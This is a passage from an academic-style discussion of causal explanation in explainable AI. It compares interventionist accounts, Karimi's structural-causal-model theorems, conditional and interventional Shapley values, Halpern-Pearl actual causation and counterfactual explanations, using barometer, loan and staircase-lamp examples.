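Woodward's conditions help to tell the difference. Suppose the bank tells the rejected loan applicant, who earns 25,000 and has missed no payments, "Income 70 percent, missed payments 30 percent." She learns which entries mattered, but this answers no what-if question. "You would have been accepted with an income of 40,000" answers one, but doesn't tell her what would have happened at 35,000. "With no more than two missed payments, you need an income of at least 30,000" is a generalisation that covers her actual case and every other income she might have had. Adding that three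 missed payments lead to rejection at any income would make the explanation deeper still.

In the asthma case, the pattern in the hospital's records holds only under its policy on intensive care, but the effect of the "asthma" entry on the model's *prediction* is invariant under changes to that policy. So an explanation of a model can rest on a very stable relationship even when the pattern the model learned is fragile.

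Woodward's measure of depth may favour too much detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Franklin-Hall and Weslake object that lower-level explanations will always answer more what-if questions. The deepest explanation of a network's output would then be a useless list of all its numbers. One answer is that a coarser fact can make the finer ones irrelevant. If the arthropod classifier responds only to whether there is a web in the picture, then once we know that there is one, the colour of each pixel gives no further information about the label. In a real network this would probably hold only approximately.

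Whether a description of a program's inputs and outputs counts as a causal explanation also depends on which account of causal explanation one accepts. Interventionists accept the description if it correctly states how the outputs vary when someone changes the inputs. Many supporters of mechanistic explanation, who explain a system's behaviour by its parts and how they interact, would call it at best a sketch because it leaves out what happens between input and output. The demand that explanations be causal can therefore be much harder to meet on a mechanistic account than on an interventionist one.

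### Karimi's two theorems

The position paper by Karimi belongs at the ambitious end. Researchers often blame disagreements in explainable AI on the lack of a ground truth, a standard that would settle which explanation is correct. Karimi replies that there is one, namely the true structural causal model of the system in question. He sorts what people want to know into six questions:

| Subject | Questions | What a correct answer has to match |
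|---|---|---|
| Data | What explains how the data are distributed? What underlying factors generate them? | Observed distribution and generating factors |
| Model | How does the model turn inputs into outputs? How do its internal mechanisms work? | Effects of interventions |
| Decision | Why did the model make this decision for this input? Why would a different input have changed it? | Counterfactuals |

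He defines an answer as "accurate and complete" if it coincides exactly with what the true SCM predicts, and then states two theorems.

According to the *sufficiency* theorem, anyone with full access to the true SCM can answer all six questions accurately and completely, provided that the SCM has no causal loops or unmeasured confounders and its background variables are well defined. The proof goes through the questions in turn. The equations and the probabilities of the background factors determine how the data are distributed. Following the equations forward from the inputs shows how the outputs arise. Abduction, action and prediction give the counterfactuals.

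According to the *necessity* theorem, an SCM that differs from the true one in even a single equation, or in the probabilities of its background factors, will give a wrong answer to at least one of the six questions. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose such an SCM gave the right answer to all six. Because it differs from the true one, it must give different data, different effects of interventions or different counterfactuals somewhere, so at least one of its answers is wrong.

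The word "must" in that argument depends on an extra assumption, which Karimi states just before the theorem. He assumes that the six questions are enough to tell any two SCMs in the relevant class apart. If M is the true SCM and M′ a different one, there is always a question Q with Q(M′) ≠ Q(M). The theorem then takes two steps:

1. M′ differs from M, so by the assumption there is a question Q with Q(M′) ≠ Q(M).
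2. By definition, the correct answer to Q is Q(M), so M′ gets Q wrong.

So the necessity comes entirely from the definition and the assumption. Someone who thinks an approximate or correlational answer can be a good explanation can reject the definition without finding a mistake in the proof.

The assumption is also questionable. Karimi defends it for SCMs that give the same data but have an arrow pointing a different way, and an intervention can tell those apart. But in the storm example, air pressure had the equation A = F, and F was 1 with probability 0.20. We could replace this with A = 1 − G, where G is 1 with probability 0.80 and, like F, is independent of the other background factors. The equation and the probabilities are different, so this SCM is wrong under the theorem. Yet pressure is still low on 20 percent of days, and every association, intervention and counterfactual involving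 pressure, needle and storms stays the same.

The two SCMs could differ only in their answers to the question about underlying factors, and there the only difference is whether we talk about what causes low pressure or what prevents it. Karimi could exclude one of them from the class of models he considers, but then the exclusion would establish what the theorem was supposed to establish.

Even if we grant the assumption, the theorem is weaker than the word "necessity" suggests. A wrong SCM fails at least one question, but that doesn't mean every question requires the true SCM. Someone who wrongly believes that barometers cause storms can still run the storm model with a high barometer reading and a low one, and correctly explain why it returned 59 percent instead of 6.

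### Which causal model?

That person is wrong about the world's SCM but right about the model's. Karimi separates the predictive model from the causal model of the world in a footnote, and he assigns questions to one or the other. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about the world, while questions about a network's internal architecture are about the model. But both theorems refer to a single true SCM of the process that generates the data. In the storm example, this would naturally be an SCM of the weather, which does not describe the program, so it is not enough to explain the program's forecasts. One could fix this by combining the weather and the program in one large SCM.

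The proof of necessity has a more serious problem. When Karimi comes to the question of how the model turns inputs into outputs, he argues that without causal information we can estimate only P(Y | X), the probability of an output given an input. A hidden variable might affect both X and Y, he warns, or Y might cause X. These are real dangers if Y is the storm. But if Y is the *forecast*, air pressure can affect it only through the needle's reading, and the forecast can't move the needle that it is based on. For a deterministic program and a complete input x, seeing and doing come to the same thing:

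P(Y = f(x) | X = x) = P(Y = f(x) | do(X = x)) = 1

Confounding can still mislead someone who looks at one input and ignores the others, as with the legs and webs in the arthropod pictures. But rerunning the program with that input changed shows whether it affects the output, and this doesn't require knowing what causes spiders to have webs.

Karimi's case is much stronger for questions about what a person should do. He gives "How can I change my loan rejection?" as an example of a question about decisions. Suppose the applicant who earns 25,000 takes an expensive course to get a better job. Her income rises to 32,000, but the fees make her miss three payments, and the model rejects her again. It was true that the model would have accepted her with an income of 30,000 if nothing else had changed. But to advise her well, the bank also needed to know how the course would affect her payments,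 which is a fact about the world.

Karimi anticipates the complaint that his result is a tautology and replies that the theorems describe a *normative ideal*. He compares the true SCM to the Bayes optimal classifier, the most accurate classifier possible in theory, which researchers rarely have but try to approximate. This is a fair defence of the definition, since a clear target can be useful even if the theorem about it is trivial. But the comparison suits questions about the world better than questions about the model, because the model's developer already has its equations.

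Karimi himself writes that even a perfect structural causal model (SCM) of an image's pixels would be unhelpful until somebody translated it into terms that people use. The true SCM is therefore sufficient for accurate answers in his sense, but not for an explainee's understanding.

He also concedes that correlation-based explanations, such as feature importances and saliency maps, may be enough when the aim is only to detect patterns, biases or anomalies. How much causal grounding an explanation needs, on his view, depends on what the person wants to do with it. But a saliency map shows which parts of an image the output is most sensitive to, so it already contains some causal information about the model. It is merely correlational only if we want to know about the world rather than the model.

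### Explanations that don't cite causes

Some explanations don't seem to be causal. A parent can't divide 23 strawberries equally among three children because 23 isn't divisible by 3. A more famous example is the city of Königsberg, where nobody could take a walk that crossed every bridge exactly once. Euler proved that whether such a walk is possible depends on how the bridges connect. People can intervene on the layout by building or demolishing bridges, but the link between the layout and the possibility of the walk is mathematical.

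The philosopher Michael Strevens replies that in such cases the mathematics only represents a structure that limits causal processes, such as the routes people can walk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his argument suggestive but expresses doubt that it covers the strawberry example.

Trained models provide similar examples. Two switches control a lamp on a staircase, and the lamp is on when exactly one of them is up. A model computes a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b, where each x is 1 if the switch is up and 0 if it is down, and predicts "on" if the total is above zero. However long someone trains it, it will get at least one of the four combinations wrong. To get them all right, it would need:

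- both down, lamp off: b ≤ 0
- one up, lamp on: a₁ + b > 0 and a₂ + b > 0
- both up, lamp off: a₁ + a₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two conditions in the middle gives a₁ + a₂ + 2b > 0, so a₁ + a₂ + b > −b. Since b ≤ 0, −b is at least zero, which contradicts the last condition. This proof explains why every attempt to train the model fails, and it includes nothing about what happened during training.

Other explanations are true by definition. Suppose a lender defines approval as having a score of at least 620. If an applicant scores 640, her score doesn't cause the approval, because the two aren't separate events. Telling her about the cut-off is still informative.

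These examples refute the claim that every explanation states a cause, but they are a weaker objection to requiring causal explanations of particular predictions. Non-causal explanations often show why something is possible or impossible, whereas causal ones typically show why one possible outcome occurred instead of another. Someone who asks why a model labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle" is asking for a causal explanation. The applicant with 640 points can also ask why she got 640 and not 600, and the answer will explain how her entries affected the score.

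### Doing without an explanation

London (2019) instead objects that medicine accepts treatments even when nobody knows how they work. If doctors can prescribe a drug without knowing its mechanism, it seems unfair to demand more of a diagnostic program that has proved accurate.

The reply is that a mechanism is only one kind of causal knowledge. A randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how. By Woodward's standard this is causal information, because it says what would happen to patients if they took the drug or didn't. So medicine still relies on causal knowledge in these cases, even though it lacks a mechanism.

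The comparison also sets a higher standard for AI than it seems to. The equivalent of a drug trial would be to randomly choose which patients' doctors use the program, and then compare how the patients fare. Testing a program's accuracy on past records involves no such intervention. Accuracy on the hospital's records, for instance, would not have made it safe to send pneumonia patients home on the model's advice.

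Boge and Mosig use the history of scurvy to argue that knowing mechanisms is still useful. In what many consider the first randomised controlled trial in medicine, the naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons were an effective remedy. The British navy introduced a daily ration in 1797, but for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed and nobody knew why. People had been boiling the juice, storing it in copper or replacing the lemons with West Indian limes, all of which made the remedy much less effective. The reason became clear only after researchers identified vitamin C in 1933, which also led to a cheap synthetic version.

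Boge and Mosig conclude that in areas such as medicine, explanations of AI systems should meet the same strict conditions as scientific ones. The story doesn't quite support that, because it also shows that the navy was right to hand out lemons long before anyone could explain why they worked. An explanation adds some idea of when a remedy that has worked so far will stop working.

Durán defends a related position called reliabilism. On this view, we can be justified in trusting a system's results because the process that produces them is reliable, even if we can't explain them. Most people trust a pocket calculator on this basis. Reliabilism fits well with his view that much of the output of explainable AI isn't really explanatory, since reliability gives us a reason to trust a system even without an explanation.

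However, a system can be reliable under one set of conditions and not under another. No one could tell from the pneumonia model's record of success that this success depended on the hospital's policy, but an explanation that mentioned asthma would at least give a doctor reason to ask why it mattered. A reliabilist can answer that we should recheck the model's accuracy whenever conditions change. That is sensible, but someone has to know which changes matter, and patients could die if the only way to find out is to wait for errors.

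London and Durán give reasons we might sometimes do without an explanation, but these don't show that we can explain a prediction without giving its causes.

### Different explanations for different purposes

Pluralists think it is a mistake to look for a single kind of explanation. Boge and Mosig hold that even one phenomenon may have several explanations, and that whether an explanation succeeds depends on the aims and interests of the people who give and receive it. They expect the same of explainable AI, where one method may support several types of explanation and several methods may support the same type.

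This fits the examples. An engineer who wants to know why the staircase model never works needs the algebra. An applicant who wants a different decision needs to know which changes to her entries would produce one, and perhaps what those changes would involve in real life. A regulator looking for signs of bias may be satisfied with a correlation between applicants' sex and the bank's decisions, at least as a reason to investigate further. Woodward's account is compatible with this, because it doesn't deny that some explanations are non-causal.

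Explanations can serve different purposes, but that doesn't make every answer acceptable. If missed payments played no part in the bank's decision to reject the applicant who earned 25,000, an explanation that cites them is false, whatever her interests are.

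## Measuring how inputs cause a prediction

The bank can check whether missed payments contributed to a rejection by changing that entry and rerunning its model. If the model has several inputs, someone must also decide what values the others should have during the test, and what to conclude when an input matters only in combination with another. Researchers make these decisions differently, so two methods can yield different causes for the same output even when everyone can read the model's code.

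### Dividing a prediction among the inputs

A *feature attribution* is a post-hoc explanation that gives each input a score for its share of a prediction. Many attribution methods use the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the earnings of a group of players among them. In feature attribution, the players are the inputs, and the earnings are the difference between the prediction being explained and the model's average prediction.

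Suppose we reveal the inputs one at a time. Before we know any of them, the output we expect is the average. Each new input changes this expectation, and we credit the change to the input we have just revealed. The credit depends on the order, so we average it over all possible orders. For n inputs, the score of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)] / [n × C(n − 1, |T|)]

The sum runs over every set T of inputs that doesn't contain i. The quantity v(T) is the output we expect when we know only the inputs in T, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of such sets that have the same size as T. With two inputs, the score of the first is:

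φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

The scores always add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies a certain list of conditions for a fair division. But those conditions apply only after someone has chosen v, and they don't determine what output to expect when some inputs are unknown. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), choosing v is often the most consequential modelling decision in the method.

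### Two ways to leave out an input

Suppose two barometers on the same wall always agree, and each reads low half the time. A program sounds a storm alarm when barometer 1 reads low and ignores barometer 2. If 1 stands for a low reading or an alarm, and 0 for neither, the program is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Today both barometers read low and the alarm sounds. The average output is 0.5 and today's is 1, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two inputs.

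Reading 1 determines the output, but if we know only reading 2, we could calculate the expected output in two ways. We could *condition* on reading 2. Since the barometers always agree, a low second reading means the first is also low, so an alarm is certain. Or we could *intervene* by setting the second input to "low" and drawing the first from its usual distribution. The expected output is then still 0.5, because the program ignores the second input.

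| | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| v(∅), no reading known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v({1}), only reading 1 known | 1 | 1 |
| v({2}), only reading 2 known | 1 | 0.5 |
| v({1, 2}), both known | 1 | 1 |
| Score of barometer 1 | ½(0.5) + ½(0) = 0.25 | ½(0.5) + ½(0.5) = 0.5 |
| Score of barometer 2 | ½(0.5) + ½(0) = 0.25 | ½(0) + ½(0) = 0 |

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the same function to argue that conditioning is a mistake. It gives half the credit to an input that the program never uses. They trace the mistake to a failure to distinguish observational from interventional probabilities, that is, seeing a value from setting it. To make the difference clear, they separate the real features of an object from the numbers that someone plugs into the algorithm. The real barometers agree because they have a common cause, the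 air pressure. But a person at the keyboard can enter any two readings, and the only causal fact needed to compute the effect is that the inputs cause the output:

E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

X_rest stands for the remaining inputs, which keep their usual joint distribution. They stay associated with one another but are no longer associated with the inputs that were set. The equation doesn't depend on what causes what outside the computer, so intervening, unlike conditioning, measures how the inputs affect the prediction.

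SHAP is a popular software package for computing Shapley values. Its creators, Lundberg and Lee, defined v by conditioning in 2017. Because that was hard to compute, their software approximated it by treating the inputs as independent, which amounts to intervening. Janzing and colleagues therefore consider the approximation correct and the theory behind it wrong, and they warn other researchers against changing the software to match the theory.

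In one experiment, they repeatedly picked four features at random from a set of 10,299 smartphone sensor records, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and compared the interventional and conditional scores with a benchmark. The interventional scores came closer. However, the benchmark for each input was its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average, which is the interventional Shapley value for a linear model, so the conditional scores could at best have tied. The case against conditioning rests on the argument about causes, which doesn't need the experiments.

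### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither interventional nor conditional scores are right in general. They think interventional scores suit people who want to know about a particular model, and conditional scores suit people who want to know about the data.

For the first use, they trained a model on records from the lending site LendingClub to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's entries by score, then replaced the top-ranked entries with average values one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. Conditioning also gives credit to entries that are only correlated with the ones the model uses, and changing those entries does not change the prediction.

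For the second use, they took gene activity measurements from patients with a blood cancer and simulated each patient's response to a drug. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random to be the causes and made the response the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 true causes than ranking them by interventional scores.

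In the second result, conditional scores can help find causes in the world but don't identify them. When a lasso picks the wrong gene from a correlated group, conditioning gives some of the credit to genes correlated with it, and the true cause may be among them. The scores don't show which one it is. In the alarm example, conditioning gives both barometers 0.25, although neither causes storms. So scores that are "true to the data" measure associations, not how inputs cause a prediction or how features cause an outcome. They can still help a biologist choose which genes to test in the laboratory. Chen and colleagues also found a faster way to get a similar benefit. They used a different linear model that itself spreads weight over correlated genes, and scored it by intervening. Training it took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop.

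Giving a score to an input the model doesn't use can be useful. Chen and colleagues trained a model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, and left out body mass index. Conditioning still gave body mass index a score, because it is correlated with inputs such as waist size. If a lender removed applicants' sex from its model but kept other entries that reveal it, conditioning could expose the problem by giving sex a score. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a debate about such "indirect influence", which some researchers want a score to capture and others regard as a paradox. The two sides are asking different questions. One is whether the model uses the "sex" entry, which can be tested by changing that entry, and a score of zero is then correct. The other is whether the model treats men and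 women differently on average, which a simple comparison of its outputs for the two groups would often answer.

Later work has not settled on one version of the Shapley value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that Sundararajan and Najmi distinguished four Shapley values for explaining models. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) computes both the interventional and the conditional version for prediction tasks based on US census data. "The Shapley value" of an input is therefore ambiguous unless it is reported with the method used to fill in the missing inputs.

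### The average causal effect

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, use interventions without the Shapley formula. They treat a neural network as a structural causal model and measure how setting an input to a value α changes the expected output y:

ACE(xᵢ = α) = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baselineᵢ

ACE stands for *average causal effect*. For an input with two values, the usual definition subtracts the expected output under do(xᵢ = 0) from the expected output under do(xᵢ = 1). Most inputs to a neural network have many possible values, so the effect of setting an input to a particular value is measured here by subtracting a baseline from the expected output. The baseline is the equally weighted average of E[y | do(xᵢ = a)] over all values a from the input's lowest to its highest. In the alarm example, setting barometer 1 to "low" gives an expected output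 of 1 and the baseline is 0.5, so the effect is 0.5. For barometer 2, both numbers are 0.5, so the effect is zero.

Running the network on the whole training set for every value of every input would take too long. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead approximate the network near the average input, using only the inputs' means and covariances, and then fit a curve to the results. The curve shows an input's effect at each of its values. In a network that classifies irises, for example, small petals made the network more likely to predict one species, medium petals a second and large petals a third. The curve is more useful than a single score for answering Woodward's what-if questions.

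In another experiment, they trained a network on sequences of numbers whose correct label depended only on the first three numbers. The network was right 98.94 percent of the time. Their method gave positive effects to the first two numbers and zero to the third. Because the correct label also depended on the third number, they checked this result by replacing each number in turn with random noise and rerunning the network on a million sequences. The prediction changed 1,956 times when they replaced the first number, 9 times for the second and never for the third. The zero was therefore correct, since the network did not use the third number, but the second number hardly mattered either, even though the method had given it a positive effect. *Integrated Gradients*, a method that adds up an input's influence along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one, gave the third number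 a positive score.

An average can hide effects that cancel out. The staircase lamp from the previous section is on when exactly one of its two switches is up. If a program computes this correctly and each switch is independently up half the time, the expected output is 0.5 whether switch 1 is set to "up" or "down". The same is true of switch 2, so each switch has an average causal effect of zero, even though flipping either one always changes the output. Shapley values do better here. When one switch is up and the other is down, each gets a value of 0.25, because once one switch is known, learning the other determines the output.

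Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that the inputs don't cause one another, although they may share a hidden cause. This assumption is harmless for a program whose inputs can be changed separately. It fails for a network that feeds its own output back in as its next input, so there they carry a change in one input through the rest of the sequence. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) drops the assumption. It splits an input's total effect into a direct part and a part that passes through other inputs, as when a higher income leads to higher savings. Both this method and Shapley values that account for causal context, such as *cc-Shapley* (2026), require a causal graph of the features.

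### When either of two inputs is enough

Averages don't help much to explain a single decision. The bank's model rejects applicants who earn less than 30,000 or have missed more than two payments. Let x₁ = 1 if income is too low, x₂ = 1 if too many payments were missed, and y = 1 if the model rejects the application, so y = x₁ OR x₂. An applicant who earns 25,000 and has missed three payments has the input (1, 1). The model would still reject this applicant if only one entry changed, so changing the inputs one at a time doesn't show what caused the rejection.

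Lawyers often use the *but-for test*, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Neither the applicant's income nor her missed payments pass this test, because each was enough for the model to reject her even if the other had been better. The test therefore implies that no individual entry caused the rejection, which seems wrong.

Halpern and Pearl's definition, from *Causes and Explanations*, avoids this by applying the test in altered circumstances. Roughly, x₁ = 1 is an *actual cause* of y = 1 if:

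1. both really happened,
2. there is a setting of some other variables under which changing x₁ would change y, while leaving x₁ as it was would keep y as it was, and
3. the proposed cause contains nothing superfluous.

If we set the missed payments to "not too many", the outcome depends on income, since f(1, 0) = 1 and f(0, 0) = 0. Low income is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning, so are the missed payments.

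The second condition is hard to get right. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a story in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw counts as a cause if we imagine that Billy didn't throw. But Billy's throw seems to count as a cause too if we imagine that Suzy didn't throw. Halpern and Pearl originally blocked this result with extra restrictions, but other philosophers responded with further counterexamples.

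Halpern's modified definition has a simpler rule, which lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. Under this definition, Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's isn't.

The new rule changes the result for the bank. When we test income alone, we can no longer assume there were no missed payments, so x₂ stays at its actual value of 1. Changing the income then has no effect on the decision, so low income by itself is not a cause. Changing both entries reverses the decision, and no smaller change would, so the pair is the cause. Halpern calls each entry "part of a cause" and remarks that in everyday speech, people often mean parts of causes when they say "causes".

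The rock story also shows a limit of looking only at inputs and outputs. Suppose the bank's software checks income first and stops once it finds a reason to reject. The missed payments are then like Billy's rock, because the program never got to them. Another program might check both entries every time and give the same answers. Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, note that many disputes about causation disappear if we treat a classifier as having only two layers, input and output. This is partly because that description leaves out the steps that would distinguish these two programs.

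Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, starts by defining a *sufficient explanation* as a set of values that guarantees the output whatever happens to the remaining variables, except any that the explanation lists as off limits. A good sufficient explanation contains nothing unnecessary. The rejection has two good sufficient explanations, each complete on its own: "her income was under 30,000" and "she missed more than two payments".

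Beckers then defines part of a good sufficient explanation as an actual cause if at least one alternative value couldn't replace it. By this definition, each of the two entries is an actual cause of the rejection. In his example, a lender approves a loan if the applicant's income plus five times their savings is more than 225,000. Someone with an income of 250,000 and savings of 125,000 gets the loan, and would have got it on savings alone. Having an income of 250,000 rather than 200,000 is still an actual cause, because 250,000 is enough by itself and 200,000 isn't. This is useful to know if the applicant wants to spend the savings before applying, although the lender would have approved this loan at either income.

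Beckers defines these concepts on a causal model of the target domain, such as the applicants' finances, because he wants explanations that guide action. He shows that if no input causes another, several kinds of sufficiency become indistinguishable, as do several kinds of counterfactual dependence. He therefore considers methods that assume such independence severely limited. He is right about advice on how to act, but a program's inputs do not cause one another if people can set them separately, so explaining what the program did does not require choosing between his kinds of sufficiency.

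To get a Shapley value for the rejection, we need to know how common the two problems are. Suppose each affects half of all applicants, independently of the other. The average output is then 0.75. Revealing either entry first raises the expected output to 1, and revealing it second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each entry ½(0.25) + ½(0) = 0.125. But if each problem affects only a tenth of applicants, the average output is 0.19 and each entry gets 0.405. The scores differ, even though the model and the applicant are the same, because they measure how far her entries moved the output from the population average.

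The verdicts look different again if the bank rejects only applicants who have both problems:

| | Either problem is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | neither entry is a cause | each entry is a cause |
| Original Halpern-Pearl definition | each entry is a cause | each entry is a cause |
| Halpern's modified definition | the pair is the cause | each entry is a cause |
| Beckers's sufficient explanations | each entry is an explanation | the pair is an explanation |
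| Interventional Shapley value, each problem affecting half of applicants | 0.125 each | 0.375 each |

*What caused what?* (2017) criticises the modified definition because it arguably gets these cases backwards. The definition identifies the pair as the cause when one entry would be enough, and single entries as causes when both are needed. The paper's proposed measure identifies one entry or the other in the first case, without deciding between them, and the pair in the second.

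Karimi blames much of the disagreement in explainable AI on researchers' failure to look for the true causal model. In this example, the bank's rule is the program's true causal model and everyone knows it, but the definitions still give different verdicts because they suit different questions. The applicant needs to know that she must fix both problems, which the modified definition shows. An auditor who wants to know whether missed payments can lead to rejection learns more from the original definition. Halpern himself knows of no convincing argument that one definition is right, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

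Finding actual causes can also be slow. A program with 30 yes-or-no inputs has more than a billion sets of inputs that might be the cause. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) proposes approximate algorithms for the search.

### Counterfactual explanations

We can also look for a change that would reverse the decision, instead of dividing up the credit. Wachter and colleagues introduced *counterfactual explanations* into explainable AI in 2017. Carloni and colleagues describe a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change to an input that changes a classifier's prediction. For the applicant with two problems, the explanation would be "The model would have accepted you if you had earned 30,000 and missed only two payments." It contains the same pair as Halpern's modified definition, income and missed payments, and also gives the applicant the thresholds.

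Carloni and colleagues warn against confusing counterfactual explanations with the counterfactuals in Pearl's hierarchy. A causal counterfactual describes what would have happened after a given change, whereas a counterfactual explanation is found by starting from the outcome someone wants and searching for a change that produces it. For a program with known inputs, each step of the search is still a full causal counterfactual, because it reruns the same case with different input values. Beckers points out that the method holds all the other inputs fixed. That suits an explanation of the model, but he thinks it guides action only where people can actually hold the other things fixed.

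The search also depends on what counts as "smallest". A person has to decide whether 5,000 more in income is a bigger change than one fewer missed payment. Even with a fixed measure, two changes can tie for smallest. In an example from Liu and Lorini, Alice is an employed woman who rents her flat. A classifier accepts applicants who are employed and are either male or own property, so it rejects her. Changing only her sex or only her property ownership would reverse the decision.

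If the lender tells Alice only, "You would have been accepted if you owned your home," the statement is true but leaves out the discrimination. Liu and Lorini also give the sufficient reason for the decision, which is that she is not male and does not own her home. As long as both facts hold, changing her job or address would not help. So a true counterfactual explanation can omit a fact, here Alice's sex, that the sufficient reason for the same decision has to include. The reverse is true for the applicant with two problems, because one sufficient reason can omit her missed payments while the counterfactual explanation has to include them.

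### Inputs that never occur

A common objection to interventional methods is that they test a model on impossible inputs. To find the alarm's interventional scores, we had to work out what the program does when one barometer reads low and the other high, which never happens. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Aas, Jullum and Løland object to interventional scores in risk management for this reason, arguing that the scores can be implausibly large when inputs are highly correlated.

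For example, suppose training on the barometer data produces the program 11x₁ − 10x₂ instead of x₁. It returns 0 when both readings are 0 and 1 when both are 1, so no test on real data could distinguish the two programs. If today's readings are both 1, the interventional score is 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 for barometer 1 and −10 × 0.5 = −5 for barometer 2. These scores are very large given that the output is only 0.5 above average. They come entirely from how the program handles combinations of readings that have never been observed.

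The reply is that the scores accurately describe the program. If one barometer jams, the output could be 11 or −10, and the person who relies on the alarm would want to know this in advance. Conditional scores would not reveal this risk, because they would be 0.25 for each barometer under both programs, and even under a program that uses only barometer 2. But if the readings will always agree, the large scores distract someone who only wants to understand normal behaviour.

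Restricting interventions to realistic inputs can give credit back to an input the model ignores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* mentions Shapley values that fill in missing inputs only with realistic combinations, and Liu and Lorini's framework lets a modeller rule out some inputs, such as a male applicant who is pregnant. In the alarm example, barometer 2 realistically reads low only when barometer 1 does too. Under this restriction, setting barometer 2 to low is no different from observing that it is low, so barometer 2 gets credit again. Similarly, if we rule out readings that disagree, "barometer 2 reads low" becomes a sufficient reason for the alarm.

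*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* concludes that both versions have serious problems, since conditioning requires a further model of how the inputs are related and intervening runs the model on inputs outside its data. Chen and colleagues note that the two versions agree when inputs are independent, and suggest rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors. For the alarm, that might mean replacing both readings with the air pressure, but the explanation could then no longer show which barometer the program uses. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) instead splits the Shapley value so that it can explain both the model and the dependencies among the inputs.

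### What attribution scores can't reveal

Even with realistic inputs, a score may not answer the question people use it for. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over some baseline inputs. It is *linear* if, when a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The conditional version of the Shapley value isn't linear in this sense, since it gave a score of 0.25 to an input that contributes nothing. The paper's results still apply to it when the inputs are independent, because it then gives the same scores as the interventional version.

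A model with one input is enough to see the problem. Suppose a lender scores applicants by income alone, and the baseline is a person who earns 20,000 and has a score of 0.2. An applicant who earns 40,000 has a score of 0.6. Since income is the only input, completeness forces its attribution to be 0.4. Now compare two models that fit this description:

| Income | 20,000 | 35,000 | 40,000 | 41,000 |
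|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Income has the same attribution in both models, but earning slightly more would raise the applicant's score under model A and lower it under model B. A positive attribution therefore doesn't mean that increasing the input increases the output. If model B's score fell to 0.2 at an income of 40,000, the attribution would be zero, even though income would matter a great deal.

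The theorem generalises this. A user sees only the attribution scores and has to decide between two descriptions of how a model behaves near a given input, such as "rising" and "falling". Bilodeau and colleagues measure how often the user is right in the worst case, for models that fit each description. They prove that no way of using the scores is guaranteed to beat a coin flip, which would be right half the time under either description. The result holds if the baseline includes values outside the region in question and the class of models is rich enough to contain many piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models don't, and the scores do show how linear models behave.

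Bilodeau and colleagues also look beyond the worst case, with a result about the average over a set of simple polynomial models and experiments on eight standard datasets, where these methods could also fail. This matters because a method could fail on contrived models while working well on the ones people actually train. As a practical example, they cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measured benefit for patients' survival, an inference that isn't valid in general.

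*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that scores for individual inputs can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and it proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. For the applicant with two problems, a group score would at least avoid dividing responsibility between entries whose effects can't be separated by changing one entry alone.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then querying the model many times. To find out whether a diagnostic model relies on a watermark on X-ray images, we can vary only the watermark and see whether the output changes. In the lending example, testing incomes of 40,000 and 41,000 is enough to tell model A from model B. This method repeats the simple test from the beginning of the section as often as necessary, but we still have to choose which values to try. A thousand runs with incomes between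 39,000 and 41,000 would not reveal a cut-off at 45,000.

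## Tracing the steps between input and output

Changing a model's inputs shows what its output depends on, but not how the model computes it. Suppose two programs add three numbers, x, y and z. Program A computes u = x + y and returns u + z. Program B computes v = y + z and returns x + v. Both return the same total for every input, so changing an input has the same effect on either program's output, even though the intermediate steps differ.

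The difference can matter for inputs that nobody has tried. Suppose both programs store any intermediate result above 99 as 99. Given 60, 60 and −50, program A adds 60 and 60, stores 99 instead of 120, and returns 49. Program B first computes 60 − 50 = 10 and returns the correct total of 70. Tests with small numbers would not reveal program A's error, but someone who knew the steps and the storage limit could predict it.

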